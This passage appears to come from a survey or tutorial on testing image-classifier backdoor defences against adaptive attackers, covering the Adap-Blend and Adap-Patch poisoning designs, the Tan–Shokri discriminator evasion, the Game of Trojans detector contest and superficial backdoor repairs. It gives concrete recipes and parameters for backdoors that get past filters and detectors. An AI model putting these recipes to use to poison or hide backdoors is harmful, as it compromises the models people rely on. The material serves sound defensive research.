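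The inventors of a defence know it best but have the least to gain from breaking it. Carlini and colleagues ask them to try as hard as they can, once the defence is finished, to show that it doesn't work. It is doubtful that many do. Many backdoor-defence papers don't consider an adaptive attacker at all, and the results of Tramèr and colleagues show that an adaptive test can provide little evidence that a defence works. *Evaluating the Robustness of the "Ensemble Everything Everywhere" Defense* (2024) makes the same criticism of a more recent image defence, and argues that after so many failures a new defence needs unusually strong evidence.

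Outsiders have a better incentive, but few do this work. In 2019, Carlini and colleagues counted about one paper re-evaluating old defences for every ten that proposed new ones. Missing code makes the work much slower. In the 2018 study, Athalye and colleagues spent five times as long rebuilding the defences as attacking them. Publishing the code and trained models is therefore one of the most useful things an inventor can do.

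Outsiders are also biased, because a broken defence makes a better paper than an intact one. Tramèr and colleagues dealt with this by sending their results to the defences' inventors before publication. The inventors of twelve of the thirteen defences replied, and all accepted that the attacks worked.

### When an attack fails

A failed attack can mean that the defence is strong or that the attack is weak. Tramèr and colleagues found a weak attack in an inventor's tests of their own defence. Two nearly identical versions of the attack had success rates of 8.5% and 32%, when the gap would normally be a few points. The code skipped a standard step that keeps each change to the image at a useful size, so many of the changes were far too small. A simple attack by Tramèr and colleagues reduced the defence's accuracy on CIFAR-10 to 0% without setting off its detector.

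Zimmermann, Brendel and colleagues (2022), in *Increasing Confidence in Adversarial Robustness Evaluations*, detect weak attacks by planting adversarial examples that a good attack has to find. They take a defended network and one test image, and make two groups of random variations on the image. One group differs only mildly from the original, and the other differs by as much as the threat model allows. They then replace the network's last layer with one that tells the two groups apart perfectly, so every image in the second group is an adversarial example. If the attack used by the defence's inventors finds none, its failure against the original network is only weak evidence that the defence works.

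The original attacks on eleven of thirteen published defences failed this check. Other researchers had already broken nine of these defences, and Zimmermann and colleagues broke the other two. A defence may still be strong if the attack used to test it fails the check, but surviving that attack is no longer a reason to think so.

The check can't be applied directly to attacks that poison data, because they happen before there is a trained network to modify. A tester can instead use a simpler idea from Carlini and colleagues, which is to weaken the defence on purpose and see whether the attack succeeds. For example, the tester could lower the number of images that Spectral Signatures removes until almost all the poisoned images stay in the training set. If the attack still fails, the problem is in the attack.

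### When to stop searching

Even a careful search can miss an attack. Athalye and colleagues point out that an attacker needs only one attack that works, while the defender has to show that none exists. A longer standard list of attacks cannot solve this problem. Tramèr and colleagues argue informally that for any given attack, somebody can build a weak defence that stops it. They also compared their results with those of AutoAttack, a leading automatic tool, on four defences. AutoAttack only partly defeated two that they had broken completely.

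Without a proof, deciding when to stop trying to improve an attack is a judgement. Tramèr and colleagues explain why they stopped for the defence with a detector for each class. The defence was simple and showed no sign of blocking the gradient, and their attack was simple too. Doubling the number of steps and restarting the search ten times lowered accuracy by only one more percentage point. These reasons don't rule out a better attack, but readers can check them.

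Designers of a defence sometimes stop testing it too early. One team dismissed a stronger attack on its randomised defence as "computationally impossible". Athalye and colleagues reduced the network's accuracy from 32.8% to 0.0% by averaging the gradient over many random choices. They also argue that tests generally should not limit the attacker's computing time, because a defence that takes ten seconds to break is no more robust than one that takes one second.

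Searching takes longer with backdoors, because each new version of the poison requires training a network. A tester can try 100 versions overnight on CIFAR-10, but the same search could take weeks on ImageNet-1K. This is a good reason to keep using CIFAR-10 for adaptive tests. An attack that breaks a defence there is enough to show that the defence doesn't work in general, so the larger experiment is unnecessary. If all 100 versions fail, it is still unclear whether the defence would hold up on larger images.

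### Is an all-knowing attacker realistic?

A test against an adaptive attacker assumes that the attacker has full knowledge of the defence, even though a real attacker may never have heard of it. The usual justification is Kerckhoffs' principle, a rule from 19th-century cryptography that a system should stay secure even if everything about it except the key is public. Carlini and colleagues consider it unreasonable to expect a defence to stay secret. Secrecy is especially unlikely for backdoor defences, since most of the papers come with public code. A defence that withstands a fully informed attacker also withstands a less informed one, but the reverse doesn't hold.

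The reply is weaker for an attacker who can only poison data. This attacker has to act before the victim trains the network, and the victim can then choose among many defences, including some invented after the poisoned images were published. An attack tailored to Spectral Signatures may fail against a defence that works differently. But this helps the defender only if the attacker prepared for the wrong defence, and an attacker may be able to design poison that gets past several popular defences at once. A fair test therefore needs a threat model that specifies which defences the attacker knows about.

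### Why simple attacks still belong in the test

Tramèr and colleagues want papers to focus on adaptive attacks and move non-adaptive ones to an appendix, but they still want researchers to run both. A defence must withstand old attacks, though that isn't sufficient, and some defences fail even at this, as Compatibility Clustering did against BadNets. Designers who go straight to an elaborate tailored attack could miss such a failure. Carlini and colleagues report that unmodified existing attacks have defeated many defences against adversarial examples.

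Simple attacks also help testers spot faulty adaptive ones. An attacker who knows the defence can still run BadNets, so the best adaptive attack should do at least as well as BadNets under the same threat model. If BadNets reaches an ASR of 40% against a defence and an attack designed for that defence reaches only 10%, the defence does not fully stop BadNets and the tailored attack needs more work.

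## Adaptive attackers who control only training data

When an attacker can only supply training data, the victim can filter out unusual-looking examples before training. Koh, Steinhardt and Liang (2018), in *Stronger Data Poisoning Attacks Break Data Sanitization Defenses*, tested such filters against attacks designed to get past them. By adding poisoned examples equal to 3% of the clean training set, they raised test error from 3% to 24% for a spam classifier trained on the Enron emails, and from 12% to 29% for a classifier trained on IMDB film reviews.

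These results concern text, simple linear classifiers and attacks on overall accuracy, not backdoors. The attacker uses no trigger and tries to cause as many mistakes as possible on ordinary inputs. A user who measured clean accuracy would probably notice an error rate of 24%, whereas a good backdoor leaves clean accuracy almost unchanged. But the filters work much like those in backdoor defences.

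Koh and colleagues tested five filters. One discards examples that lie far from the centre of their class, and another does the same but measures distance only along the line between the two class centres. A third discards examples far from their nearest neighbours, a fourth discards those outside the main directions in which the data varies, and a fifth discards those that a model trained on all the data fits badly. None of the older attacks they tried got past these filters, so a test with those attacks alone would have made the filters look reliable.

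The nearest-neighbour filter is the easiest to evade. Suppose it discards any example whose fifth-nearest neighbour is far away. It would catch a single poisoned example in an empty region. But if the attacker puts six identical examples there, each has five neighbours at distance zero, so the filter scores them as the most normal examples in the dataset.

Other filters depend on summaries of the whole dataset, such as the class centres, which 3% of poison can't move very far. The attacker can therefore work out roughly which examples a filter will accept, and search among those for the most harmful ones:

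maximise the test error of the model trained on the filtered data, with at most 3% poison, all of it acceptable to the filter

This search is too slow to carry out exactly. Koh and colleagues sped it up by proving that two distinct poisoned examples, each repeated many times, can do as much damage to a two-class support vector machine (a standard linear classifier) as a more varied set.

Their attacker sees the clean training data and the test set and knows how the victim trains the model.

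The spam filter's inputs are word counts, which an attacker can set directly. Spectral Signatures and similar filters instead examine latent representations, which come from a network that the victim has not yet trained. An attacker who plants a backdoor in a neural network can therefore choose the images but not the vectors that the network will compute for them.

### Latent separability

Qi and colleagues showed that an attacker can get past these filters. They call the assumption behind the filters latent separability. Under this assumption, poisoned and clean images with the target label form separate clusters in the latent space, while the images in any other class form a single cluster. The assumption held on CIFAR-10 for all the existing attacks they examined, including ones with subtle triggers, such as WaNet.

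The clusters may form because a stamped cat still has all the features of a cat, so the network needs a very strong response to the trigger to outweigh them, and this response occurs only in poisoned images. The network may also learn the trigger as a shortcut unrelated to recognising airplanes, in which case training doesn't push it to give stamped cats and real airplanes similar representations.

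Both explanations suggest that the attacker should make the trigger a less reliable sign of the target class. Qi and colleagues add the trigger to images from all classes but change the labels of only some of them. They call the mislabelled ones payload samples and the others, which keep their correct labels, regularization samples. If y is an image's true label and t the target class, a triggered image gets the label

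t with probability 1 − η, or y with probability η

where η is the "conservatism ratio". The training set may now contain one triggered cat labelled "airplane" and another labelled "cat". The network can't fit both by looking only at the trigger, so it has to combine the trigger with other details of each picture. The representations of poisoned images then contain more of the ordinary features and a weaker response to the trigger.

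The correctly labelled images also weaken the backdoor, so the attacker compensates with faint or partial triggers in the training data and a stronger trigger at test time. The full-strength trigger pushes the prediction towards the target class more strongly than the faint triggers in the correctly labelled images did. Varying the training triggers also helps to scatter the poisoned images in the latent space, so they are less likely to form a cluster.

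Qi and colleagues built two attacks in this way. Adap-Blend is based on the older Blended attack and uses a Hello Kitty picture as its trigger. If x is the image, T the trigger picture and α the opacity, the triggered image is

(1 − α) · x + α · T

At test time, the attacker adds the whole picture at opacity α = 0.2. For training, the attacker cuts the picture into 16 pieces, adds a random half of them to each image and lowers α to 0.15. The opacity summed over the pieces is 16 × 0.2 = 3.2 at test time and 8 × 0.15 = 1.2 in training, so the test trigger is about 2.7 times as strong. With η = 1/2, the attacker uses 150 payload images and 150 correctly labelled ones.

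Adap-Patch uses four small patches. Each poisoned training image gets one of them, at an opacity between 20% and 50%, and each test image gets two at full opacity. Patches usually cause a clearer separation than blended pictures, so η is higher, at 2/3, which gives 150 payload images and 300 patched images that keep their correct labels. Counting every altered image, the poisoning rate on CIFAR-10 is 0.6% for Adap-Blend and 0.9% for Adap-Patch.

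### Results against four filters

The main experiment used CIFAR-10 and ResNet-20, a small network, and averaged three runs. Besides Spectral Signatures and Activation Clustering, Qi and colleagues tested two filters from 2021. SCAn tests statistically whether a class contains two groups, and SPECTRE refines Spectral Signatures with robust statistics, which are less sensitive to outliers. The table gives the attack success rate (ASR) after the defender has filtered the data and trained a new network. ISSBA and Dynamic use a different trigger for each image, and TaCT's trigger is meant to work only on images from one class. LC is the clean-label attack Label-Consistent.

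| Attack | No defence | Spectral Signatures | Activation Clustering | SCAn | SPECTRE |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BadNets | 99.9% | 1.3% | 1.1% | 1.0% | 0.8% |
| Blended | 89.0% | 58.6% | 87.8% | 87.8% | 5.7% |
| ISSBA | 95.3% | 1.1% | 95.3% | 0.9% | 1.0% |
| Dynamic | 97.5% | 72.4% | 69.7% | 46.3% | 7.7% |
| LC | 93.6% | 40.8% | 62.2% | 32.9% | 1.6% |
| TaCT | 96.5% | 96.4% | 65.2% | 0.5% | 1.7% |
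| Adap-Blend | 76.5% | 62.0% | 76.0% | 78.2% | 69.0% |
| Adap-Patch | 97.5% | 93.1% | 97.5% | 97.5% | 94.8% |

SPECTRE stopped all six existing attacks, with a highest ASR of 7.7%. Against the two adaptive attacks, the ASR was 69.0% and 94.8%. SPECTRE's results are the clearest evidence that adaptive attacks reveal weaknesses the existing attacks miss, because the other three filters had already failed against some of the existing attacks.

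The test conditions favoured the defender. Qi and colleagues let SPECTRE remove 225 images, 1.5 times the number of payload images, although a real defender wouldn't know that number. The removed images included all 150 payload images against BadNets but none against Adap-Patch. Some filters also work better if the defender trains without random cropping and flipping, so they tried both ways and reported whichever result was better for the defence.

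The adaptive attacks alter more images than most of the others, which use 150 each, and this could give them an unfair advantage. In a separate test, Qi and colleagues gave the six older attacks 300 altered images each, as many as Adap-Blend uses. SPECTRE still removed at least 98.7% of the mislabelled images in five of these attacks and all of them in TaCT, where half of the 300 have correct labels.

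### Which parts of the attack matter

The number of correctly labelled images controls a trade-off. Qi and colleagues kept the 150 payload images of Adap-Blend and varied the number of correctly labelled ones, with these results:

| Correctly labelled triggered images | ASR without defence | Payload images removed by SPECTRE | ASR after SPECTRE |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 89.0% | 67.3% | 9.1% |
| 50 | 86.5% | 45.3% | 29.2% |
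| 100 | 83.9% | 37.1% | 37.9% |
| 150 | 76.5% | 6.9% | 69.0% |
| 200 | 74.1% | 0.0% | 78.2% |
| 300 | 65.6% | 0.0% | 57.9% |
| 450 | 56.5% | 0.0% | 62.8% |

An attacker who expected no defence would use none of these images, while one who expected SPECTRE would use 150 to 200. The exact best number is uncertain because the ASR often varies by several points by chance. With 200 images, it was higher after filtering than without a defence, even though SPECTRE removed no payload images.

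Without the faint, partial triggers, Adap-Blend had an ASR of only 52.1% before filtering and 32.5% after SPECTRE, so both parts of the design are necessary. Using fewer poisoned images does not replace either part. When the plain Blended attack used only 50, SPECTRE removed 84.0% of them and left an ASR of 8.7%. When the Adap-Patch patches were used without any correctly labelled images, SPECTRE removed 94.7% of the payload.

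### Costs and limits of the attack

Getting past the filters makes the attack weaker. Without a defence, Adap-Blend has an ASR of 76.5%, compared with 89.0% for the plain Blended attack. The attacker also has to choose the amount of poison carefully. With 50 payload images, Adap-Blend's ASR was 18.1%. With around 1,000, or 2% of CIFAR-10, both adaptive attacks became much easier to detect, because the network responds strongly to a pattern that occurs so often, despite the correctly labelled images. This upper limit doesn't protect the defender, since the attacker can use less poison.

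The attacker doesn't know which network the victim will train, and the choice can make an attack less effective. On VGG-16, a larger network, Adap-Patch's ASR without a defence fell from 97.5% to 63.6%. Spectral Signatures removed more than half of the payload images of both attacks on this network, but SPECTRE removed none.

Qi and colleagues also tested the attacks on larger images, using ten ImageNet classes at 224 by 224 pixels. SPECTRE removed all the poison from two ordinary attacks but none of the payload from the adaptive ones, which had ASRs of 60.8% and 85.7% without a defence. The adaptive attacks needed more visible triggers on these images, and Adap-Patch also needed a payload of 1% of the training set. On the GTSRB traffic signs, SPECTRE again removed none of the adaptive payload, but it also missed three of the four ordinary attacks completely, so its failure there is weak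 evidence that adapting the attacks helped them evade it.

The attacks reduce the separation between poisoned and clean images in the latent space but do not remove it. Qi and colleagues still saw a difference when they used their knowledge of which images were poisoned to find the best linear boundary between the two groups. A better filter might be able to use this difference. Qi and colleagues leave open whether an attacker who controls only the training data could make the two groups indistinguishable.

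Defences that don't rely on latent separability had mixed results. Neural Cleanse, which looks for small triggers, reduced the ASR of Adap-Patch to 2.2%, about the same as for BadNets, but left Adap-Blend at 72.4%. Neural Attention Distillation (NAD) reduced Adap-Blend to 9.5% and Adap-Patch to 19.5%, but lowered clean accuracy by about ten points. Fine-Pruning failed against both attacks, but it also failed against BadNets and Blended in the same test.

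An attacker could adapt further to evade STRIP, which inspects inputs once the model is in use. STRIP lays clean images over each input and rejects the input if the prediction stays confident, as it tends to when a trigger determines the answer. When set to reject about 10% of clean inputs, STRIP caught 99.0% of the test images with the usual pair of Adap-Patch triggers. Qi and colleagues then made the two test patches partly transparent, without changing the training data. The ASR fell from 97.5% to 59.7%, but STRIP caught only 35.0% of the triggered images. Even if the attack would have worked on every image STRIP caught, it still succeeded on at least 24.7% of the triggered images (59.7 − 35.0).

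### A defence tested against attacks designed for it

Several later defences come with a claim to resist adaptive attackers who control only the training data. One of the more careful tests is in Gao, Bai and colleagues (2023), *Backdoor Defense via Adaptively Splitting Poisoned Dataset*. Their defence, ASD, acts during training and needs ten clean images per class. It divides the training set into a "clean pool", where the network learns from the images and their labels, and a "polluted pool", where it uses the images but ignores the labels. A stamped cat in the polluted pool can help the network learn what cats look like without linking the trigger to "airplane". On CIFAR-10, the division changes in three stages:

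1. For the first 60 passes through the data, the clean pool starts with the 100 known clean images and grows slowly. ASD adds the images in each class on which the network's loss is lowest.
2. For the next 30 passes, the clean pool contains the half of the whole training set with the lowest loss.
3. In the last 30 passes, ASD looks for clean images that are hard to learn, since their loss is as high as that of poisoned ones. It trains a copy of the network on the whole training set for one pass and measures how far the loss on each image falls. The loss on poisoned images falls quickly because the trigger is easy to learn, so ASD puts the images with the smallest fall into the clean pool.

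Gao and colleagues designed their first adaptive attack against the third stage. It assumes the attacker knows the training data and the victim's type of network. They trained an ordinary network as a "surrogate" for the victim's, then optimised a faint trigger covering the whole image to give poisoned images smaller gradients on the surrogate than clean images. Smaller gradients make the loss fall more slowly, so the poisoned images should no longer stand out as easy to learn. The ASR was 99.8% without a defence and 1.4% with ASD.

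The trigger works on an undefended model, and the attack also broke defences other than ASD. Gao and colleagues limited the change in each colour value to 4, 8, 16 or 32 out of 255. Anti-Backdoor Learning (ABL) failed at the three highest limits, with ASRs above 99%. DBD, an earlier defence that also trains on part of the data without labels, failed at the highest limit, with an ASR of 99.9%. ASD kept the ASR below 1.5% at all four limits.

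Their second attack optimised the trigger to move the latent representations of poisoned images towards the average of the target class. This was meant to disrupt learning from unlabelled images. The ASR fell from 99.9% without a defence to 1.5% with ASD.

Gao and colleagues think both attacks failed because the triggers were fitted to the surrogate, whereas ASD's pools and network keep changing during training. When they trained a surrogate with the same kind of loss as ASD, the first attack's ASR stayed below 5%.

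This is evidence for ASD, because both attacks targeted it and succeeded when it was absent. But both depended on a surrogate, and attackers could try other approaches. They could optimise the trigger on many networks at once, including some trained with ASD. They could also use the method of Qi and colleagues, which needs no surrogate. It adds correctly labelled images containing the trigger, which makes the trigger harder to learn, and ASD's third stage depends on the trigger being easy to learn. ABL relies on a similar assumption, and in tests by Qi and colleagues it set aside no payload images from the adaptive attacks. That is only a hint that the method would work against ASD, since ABL also found very few of the 150 poisoned images from BadNets.

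The known clean images are another possible weakness. When Gao and colleagues put up to three poisoned images in the starting set of 100, the ASR stayed below 5% for all four attacks they tried. With four poisoned images, it rose to 99.9% for the Blended attack and 98.9% for a clean-label attack. Their threat model excludes such images, but a defender who takes the starting set from the suspect data would have to inspect it carefully. The defence also worked when it started from 100 ImageNet images instead, with ASRs between 2.4% and 3.5%.

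### Reusing an adaptive attack on another defence

The attacks of Qi and colleagues have public code, which makes them convenient for papers that want to include an adaptive attack. But an attack is adaptive only relative to a particular defence. Qi and colleagues designed Adap-Blend to defeat filters that rely on latent separability. Against a defence that relies on something else, it is a fixed attack like BadNets, because nobody changed it to exploit that defence's assumptions.

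In *Mellivora Capensis*, Pu, Chen and colleagues (2024) tested their defence, MeCa, in this way. MeCa needs no clean images. It assumes that disturbing a patch of an image changes a network's prediction less if the image is poisoned than if it is clean, because the trigger dominates the prediction.

The defender repeatedly takes the images whose predictions change most, treats them as clean and makes the network unlearn them, while training it further on the rest. The resulting network has the backdoor but has lost most of its ability to do the ordinary task. The images it misclassifies are probably clean, so the defender uses them to train a new network.

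Pu and colleagues used TaCT, Adap-Blend and Adap-Patch to represent an attacker who tries to evade MeCa. MeCa reduced the ASR of all three to 0.00% on CIFAR-10, and the highest ASR on any of four datasets was 0.83%. All three attacks are older than MeCa, and SPECTRE had already stopped TaCT in experiments by Qi and colleagues.

The settings also differ from the original ones in ways that favour the defender. Pu and colleagues used a poisoning rate of 5%, or 2,500 CIFAR-10 images, which is well above the 1,000 or so at which the attacks become easy to detect. The original attacks used 150 payload images. Pu and colleagues list a separate rate of 1%, or 500 images, for correctly labelled images. If the 5% refers to the payload, they used one correctly labelled image for every five payload images, whereas the original attacks used one or two for each.

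The attacks were also much weaker than in the original experiments, even without a defence. Adap-Blend had an ASR of 53.3%, compared with 76.5% originally, and Adap-Patch had 37.3%, compared with 97.5%.

Results for SCAn, an older defence in the same comparison, suggest that these differences matter. In the original CIFAR-10 experiment, SCAn removed none of the payload images of either attack. Pu and colleagues added a step that makes the network unlearn the images SCAn flags, and this version reduced the ASR to 0.22% for Adap-Blend and 0.00% for Adap-Patch. The extra step may explain part of the improvement. But if a filter that these attacks were designed to defeat now stops them, MeCa's success against the same versions of the attacks is weak evidence that it would stop a well-prepared attacker.

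In further tests with poisoning rates of 10%, 15% and 20%, the ASR remained 0.00%. An attacker who had studied MeCa would instead poison as few images as possible, because the mathematical argument for the defence applies when there are almost as many poisoned images as clean ones. The attacker would also use faint, partial triggers, chosen so that a small disturbance changes the network's prediction.

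Reused attacks can still reveal a weakness. The attack that Gao and colleagues designed against ASD defeated ABL, which was not its target.

### An old attack and a new one against the same detector

*Improving the Sensitivity of Backdoor Detectors via Class Subspace Orthogonalization* (Yang, Miller and Kesidis, December 2025) includes both kinds of test. It covers detectors that examine a finished model without seeing its training data. Such a detector computes a score for each class and looks for an outlier. For each class t, an existing detector called MMBD searches for an artificial input that maximises the margin, which is the network's raw score for t minus its highest raw score for any other class. A backdoor tends to make an unusually large margin possible for the target class.

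Some classes have large margins even without a backdoor because they are easy to recognise. In an invented example, "airplane" is the target class and has a margin of 10, of which 6 comes from ordinary airplane features and 4 from the trigger. "Ship" has a margin of 11, all from ordinary ship features, so the target class doesn't stand out. If the detector could ignore the ordinary features of each class, the margins would be 4 for "airplane" and 0 for "ship".

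The method by Yang and colleagues, CSO, approximates this by adding a penalty to the search. The detector looks for an input z that minimises

−(margin of class t for z) + λ × (similarity between z and clean images of class t)

The penalty measures similarity in the latent space, using ten clean images per class, and λ sets its strength. On CIFAR-10, the combined detector, MMBD-CSO, correctly identified clean models as clean in 96% of trials.

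CSO assumes that the trigger's features differ from the ordinary features of the target class. Yang and colleagues first tested it on Adap-Blend, an attack designed to blur that difference in the training data. They trained ten backdoored models with an average ASR of 90.56%, and the detector caught 98%. This reuse of an older attack is more relevant than MeCa's, because Adap-Blend challenges an assumption that CSO makes. But Adap-Blend was built to hide poisoned images from a filter, and CSO does not use the training images.

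They then designed an attack against CSO itself, which they call Adaptive-Blend-2. The target class is "dog" and the trigger is a picture of a dog's face, 16 by 16 pixels. Each poisoned training image gets a different 8-by-8 piece of the face. The trigger therefore consists of ordinary dog features, which are what CSO tells the detector to ignore. The blend ratio, or opacity, ranged from 0.2 to 0.8:

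| Blend ratio | Similarity of triggered images to dogs | Similarity of dogs to each other | ASR without defence | Models detected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 0.40 | 0.67 | 88.33% | 100% |
| 0.4 | 0.54 | 0.65 | 97.22% | 100% |
| 0.6 | 0.60 | 0.68 | 99.86% | 96% |
| 0.8 | 0.64 | 0.67 | 100.00% | 90% |

At the highest ratio, the latent features of triggered images resembled those of real dogs almost as much as real dogs' features resembled each other, and the detector still caught 90% of the models. This is better evidence for CSO than the 98% for Adap-Blend, because the attack had largely achieved its aim. But detection became less reliable as the similarity increased, so refining the attack further might lower the rate again. The dog features also become quite visible in the poisoned images at high ratios.

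A detection rate of 90% is also hard to compare with the low ASRs reported for ASD and MeCa. Every model that the detector misses keeps its backdoor, and here the backdoor works on 100% of triggered images. In the main experiments, Yang and colleagues ran the detector five times on each of ten models. If they did the same here, a rate of 90% could mean that it missed one model every time or several models occasionally. In the second case, the defender could catch those models by running the detector again.

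Simpler attacks did better against CSO than the attack designed to evade it. CSO caught only 76% of the models with a backdoor from LC, a clean-label attack dating back to 2019. It also did worse on one-to-one attacks, where the trigger is meant to work only on images of one class. Its detection rate was 96% for a one-to-one version of BadNets, but fell to 70% when Yang and colleagues added correctly labelled triggered images from the other classes, much as Qi and colleagues had done. The detection rate for a one-to-one version of WaNet was 20%.

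They attribute many of the low rates to using the smallest poisoning rate at which each attack still worked, which was 0.1% for mislabelled BadNets images. An attacker can make the same choice. An attacker who had read the paper would have little reason to use the dog's face, since the BadNets variant with correctly labelled images also needs only poisoned data and escapes detection three times as often.

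## Adaptive attackers who control training or the finished model

An attacker who can only supply training data has to guess how the victim's network will respond to it. An attacker who trains the network and hands over the finished model, such as the supplier of a downloaded model, can run a detector on the network during training and adjust the weights until the detector no longer flags it. The user often receives only the finished model, with no training data to filter.

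Avoiding detection can therefore become one of the goals of training. In general form, the attacker looks for weights that minimise

task loss + backdoor loss + λ × detectability

The task loss is small when the network labels ordinary images correctly, and the backdoor loss is small when it assigns triggered images to the target class. Detectability stands for whatever the expected defence measures, and λ sets how much weight the attacker gives it.

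Suppose the attacker can choose between two networks. The first has a task loss of 0.20, a backdoor loss of 0.01 and a detectability of 0.90. The second has 0.22, 0.03 and 0.10. The first has the lower total when λ = 0 (0.21 against 0.25), but the second does when λ = 1 (0.35 against 1.11). The attacker then accepts a slightly less accurate network and a slightly weaker backdoor for a much lower risk of being caught. The supplier can also edit the weights directly or use cryptography to hide the backdoor.

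### Making triggered and clean images look alike inside the network

*Bypassing Backdoor Detection Algorithms in Deep Learning* (Tan and Shokri, 2019) used this kind of objective to defeat defences that compare latent representations. Its detectability term comes from a second network, the discriminator, which learns to predict from an image's latent representation whether the image contains the trigger. The classifier and discriminator are trained together, and the classifier's loss falls when the discriminator makes mistakes. The attacker doesn't need to know which defence the user will choose, as long as that defence relies on differences between latent representations.

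Tan and Shokri tested the attack on CIFAR-10 and the GTSRB traffic-sign dataset, using two types of network. The trigger was a white square in the corner of 5% of the training images. They compared the adapted networks with backdoored networks trained without the discriminator. In both cases, the defender used the suspect network's latent representations to filter the training data, then trained a new network on the remaining data.

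| Network and dataset | Poison left by Spectral Signatures: ordinary / adapted | ASR after Spectral Signatures: ordinary / adapted | ASR after Activation Clustering: ordinary / adapted |
|---|---|---|---|
| DenseNet, CIFAR-10 | 1.7% / 63.0% | 1.1% / 97.3% | 1.7% / 76.4% |
| VGG, CIFAR-10 | 2.4% / 46.9% | 1.5% / 97.3% | 1.9% / 96.2% |
| DenseNet, GTSRB | 1.5% / 68.5% | 0.0% / 89.9% | 0.0% / 91.4% |
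| VGG, GTSRB | 0.6% / 54.4% | 0.3% / 90.3% | 1.1% / 74.3% |

Both filters worked almost perfectly on the ordinary networks. On the adapted ones, Spectral Signatures did about as well as removing images at random. It removed 46.5% of the images in the CIFAR-10 target class and left 47% of the poison in one case and 63% in the other, while random removal would have left 53.5%. Tan and Shokri gave Activation Clustering an advantage by assuming that the defender always discards the group with the larger share of poison.

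They also tried deleting the neurons that respond most differently to clean and triggered images, a repair from the Neural Cleanse paper. On an adapted CIFAR-10 network, this eventually removed the backdoor, but accuracy fell to 20%. Resisting this repair took 1,000 passes of adapted training, whereas 30 were enough to evade the filters.

The results for the two filters depend on the defender using the attacker's network to compute the latent representations. Because the poisoned images are the same for the ordinary and adapted networks, a defender who has the data and trains a fresh network on it should get an ordinary backdoored network, on which the filters remove nearly all the poison. A user who receives only a finished model can't do this. The attack by Qi and colleagues works through the data alone, so it doesn't depend on the defender using the attacker's network.

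### Retraining the attacker and the detector in turn

In these experiments the defences stayed fixed while the attacker adapted, although a real defender might respond. Sahabandu, Niu and colleagues (2024), in *Game of Trojans*, let the detector respond as well. They used MNTD, the detector that classifies models by their outputs on chosen inputs, and repeated two steps for 20 rounds:

1. Retrain the detector to distinguish clean models from the attacker's current backdoored models.
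2. Retrain the backdoored models so that they keep their accuracy and their backdoor but produce outputs that the detector classifies as clean.

The detector was trainable but had access only to the models' outputs, not to their weights, inner activations or training data. However, it could learn from labelled examples of the attacker's latest models, whereas a real user could obtain similar examples only by reproducing the attack.

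The table gives the detector's AUC, where 50% is no better than guessing. The first figure in each cell is for a trigger that replaces part of the input, and the second is for a partly transparent trigger. The speech dataset contains one-second recordings of spoken commands.

| Dataset | Ordinary backdoor | Attacker retrains last | Detector retrains last |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 99.8% / 100% | 0% / 0% | 62.3% / 83.1% |
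| CIFAR-10 | 97.8% / 96.6% | 0% / 0% | 88.3% / 87.8% |
| CIFAR-100 | 98.6% / 93.8% | 0% / 0% | 78.1% / 86.6% |
| Speech | 99.4% / 99.9% | 3.6% / 0% | 27.7% / 75.3% |

A single attack on a fixed detector would have produced only the middle column and made MNTD look useless. The repeated game also shows that retraining the detector on the new models restores most of its accuracy on CIFAR-10, but leaves it worse than guessing for one of the speech triggers. The outcome depends heavily on who moves last. A supplier has to commit to a model before the user tests it, so the user can move last, but only if they can work out what to retrain the detector on.

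Sahabandu and colleagues also prove that at the optimal solution of their game, clean and backdoored models have the same output distribution, so a detector that sees only outputs can do no better than guess. They argue that the attacker has the advantage because a classifier usually has many more weights than the detector.

The experiments did not reach that solution. If the outputs had the same distribution, the AUC would be 50%, not 0% or 88%. An AUC of 0% means that the detector scores every backdoored model as less suspicious than every clean one, so the outputs still differ. Reversing the detector's verdicts would let ordinary backdoored models pass, but the defender can use the difference by retraining the detector.

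The attack also lowers clean accuracy. On the speech data, it fell from 83.3% to 74.8% for the first trigger, a drop a user might notice. On CIFAR-10 it fell only from 61.3% to 60.1%, but the networks were small and far less accurate than those in most backdoor research. It is unclear whether the drop would be as small on a network with 94% accuracy.

Sahabandu and colleagues also report success against Neural Cleanse, STRIP and TABOR, a refinement of Neural Cleanse. They did not retrain these detectors during the game, and they switched to an all-to-all attack, which such detectors are not designed to catch. The ordinary backdoors in the comparison apparently had a single target class, so the lower detection rates may come from the switch to all-to-all rather than from the repeated retraining.

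### Why a low ASR after repair need not mean removal

A user who doesn't trust a downloaded model can try to repair it. Researchers usually judge a repair by whether the original trigger still works, but this test doesn't distinguish removing a backdoor from suppressing it.

Suppose a network scores a picture of a cat 5 points higher for "cat" than for "airplane", and the trigger adds 8 points to "airplane", so the network answers "airplane". After a repair, the trigger adds only 4 points, and the network answers "cat" again. If every test image behaves like this one, the ASR is 0%. But the attacker needs just over 1 extra point to make the trigger work again, compared with just over 5 points in a network that ignores the trigger. A small change to the weights or the image may be enough.

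Min, Qin and colleagues (2024), in *Uncovering, Explaining, and Mitigating the Superficial Safety of Backdoor Defense*, tested this by changing the weights. They repaired backdoored networks with five existing methods, then trained the repaired networks for five passes through 1,000 images. A few of these images carried the trigger, fewer than 1% of the number in the original attack (fewer than 25 images at a 5% poisoning rate on CIFAR-10). A clean network barely learned the backdoor from so few examples, so a backdoor that returned quickly in a repaired network must have partly survived the repair.

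The backdoor returned quickly after all five repairs. Adversarial Neuron Pruning and FST, which resets the network's last layer and pushes the features it uses away from the old ones, were among the methods that had reduced the ASR most. After the extra training, the ASR recovered by an average of about 82% for Adversarial Neuron Pruning and 85% for FST.

For comparison, Min and colleagues tried an ideal repair that trains the network on images with the real trigger and correct labels. With ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10, this left an average attack success rate (ASR) of 1.3%, which rose to only 2.2% after the extra training. This repair is impractical because a defender doesn't know the trigger, but it shows that much more thorough removal is possible.

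To find out why the other repairs failed, Min and colleagues mixed the weights of the backdoored network, W₀, with those of the repaired network, W₁:

(1 − t) · W₀ + t · W₁

The mixture is the repaired network at t = 1 and the backdoored one at t = 0. For the ordinary repairs, the ASR rose above 20% at values of t below 0.5. For the ideal repair, it stayed low until the backdoored network made up more than 80% of the mixture. The ordinary repairs had apparently stopped at the first weights where the trigger no longer worked, which were still close to weights where it did.

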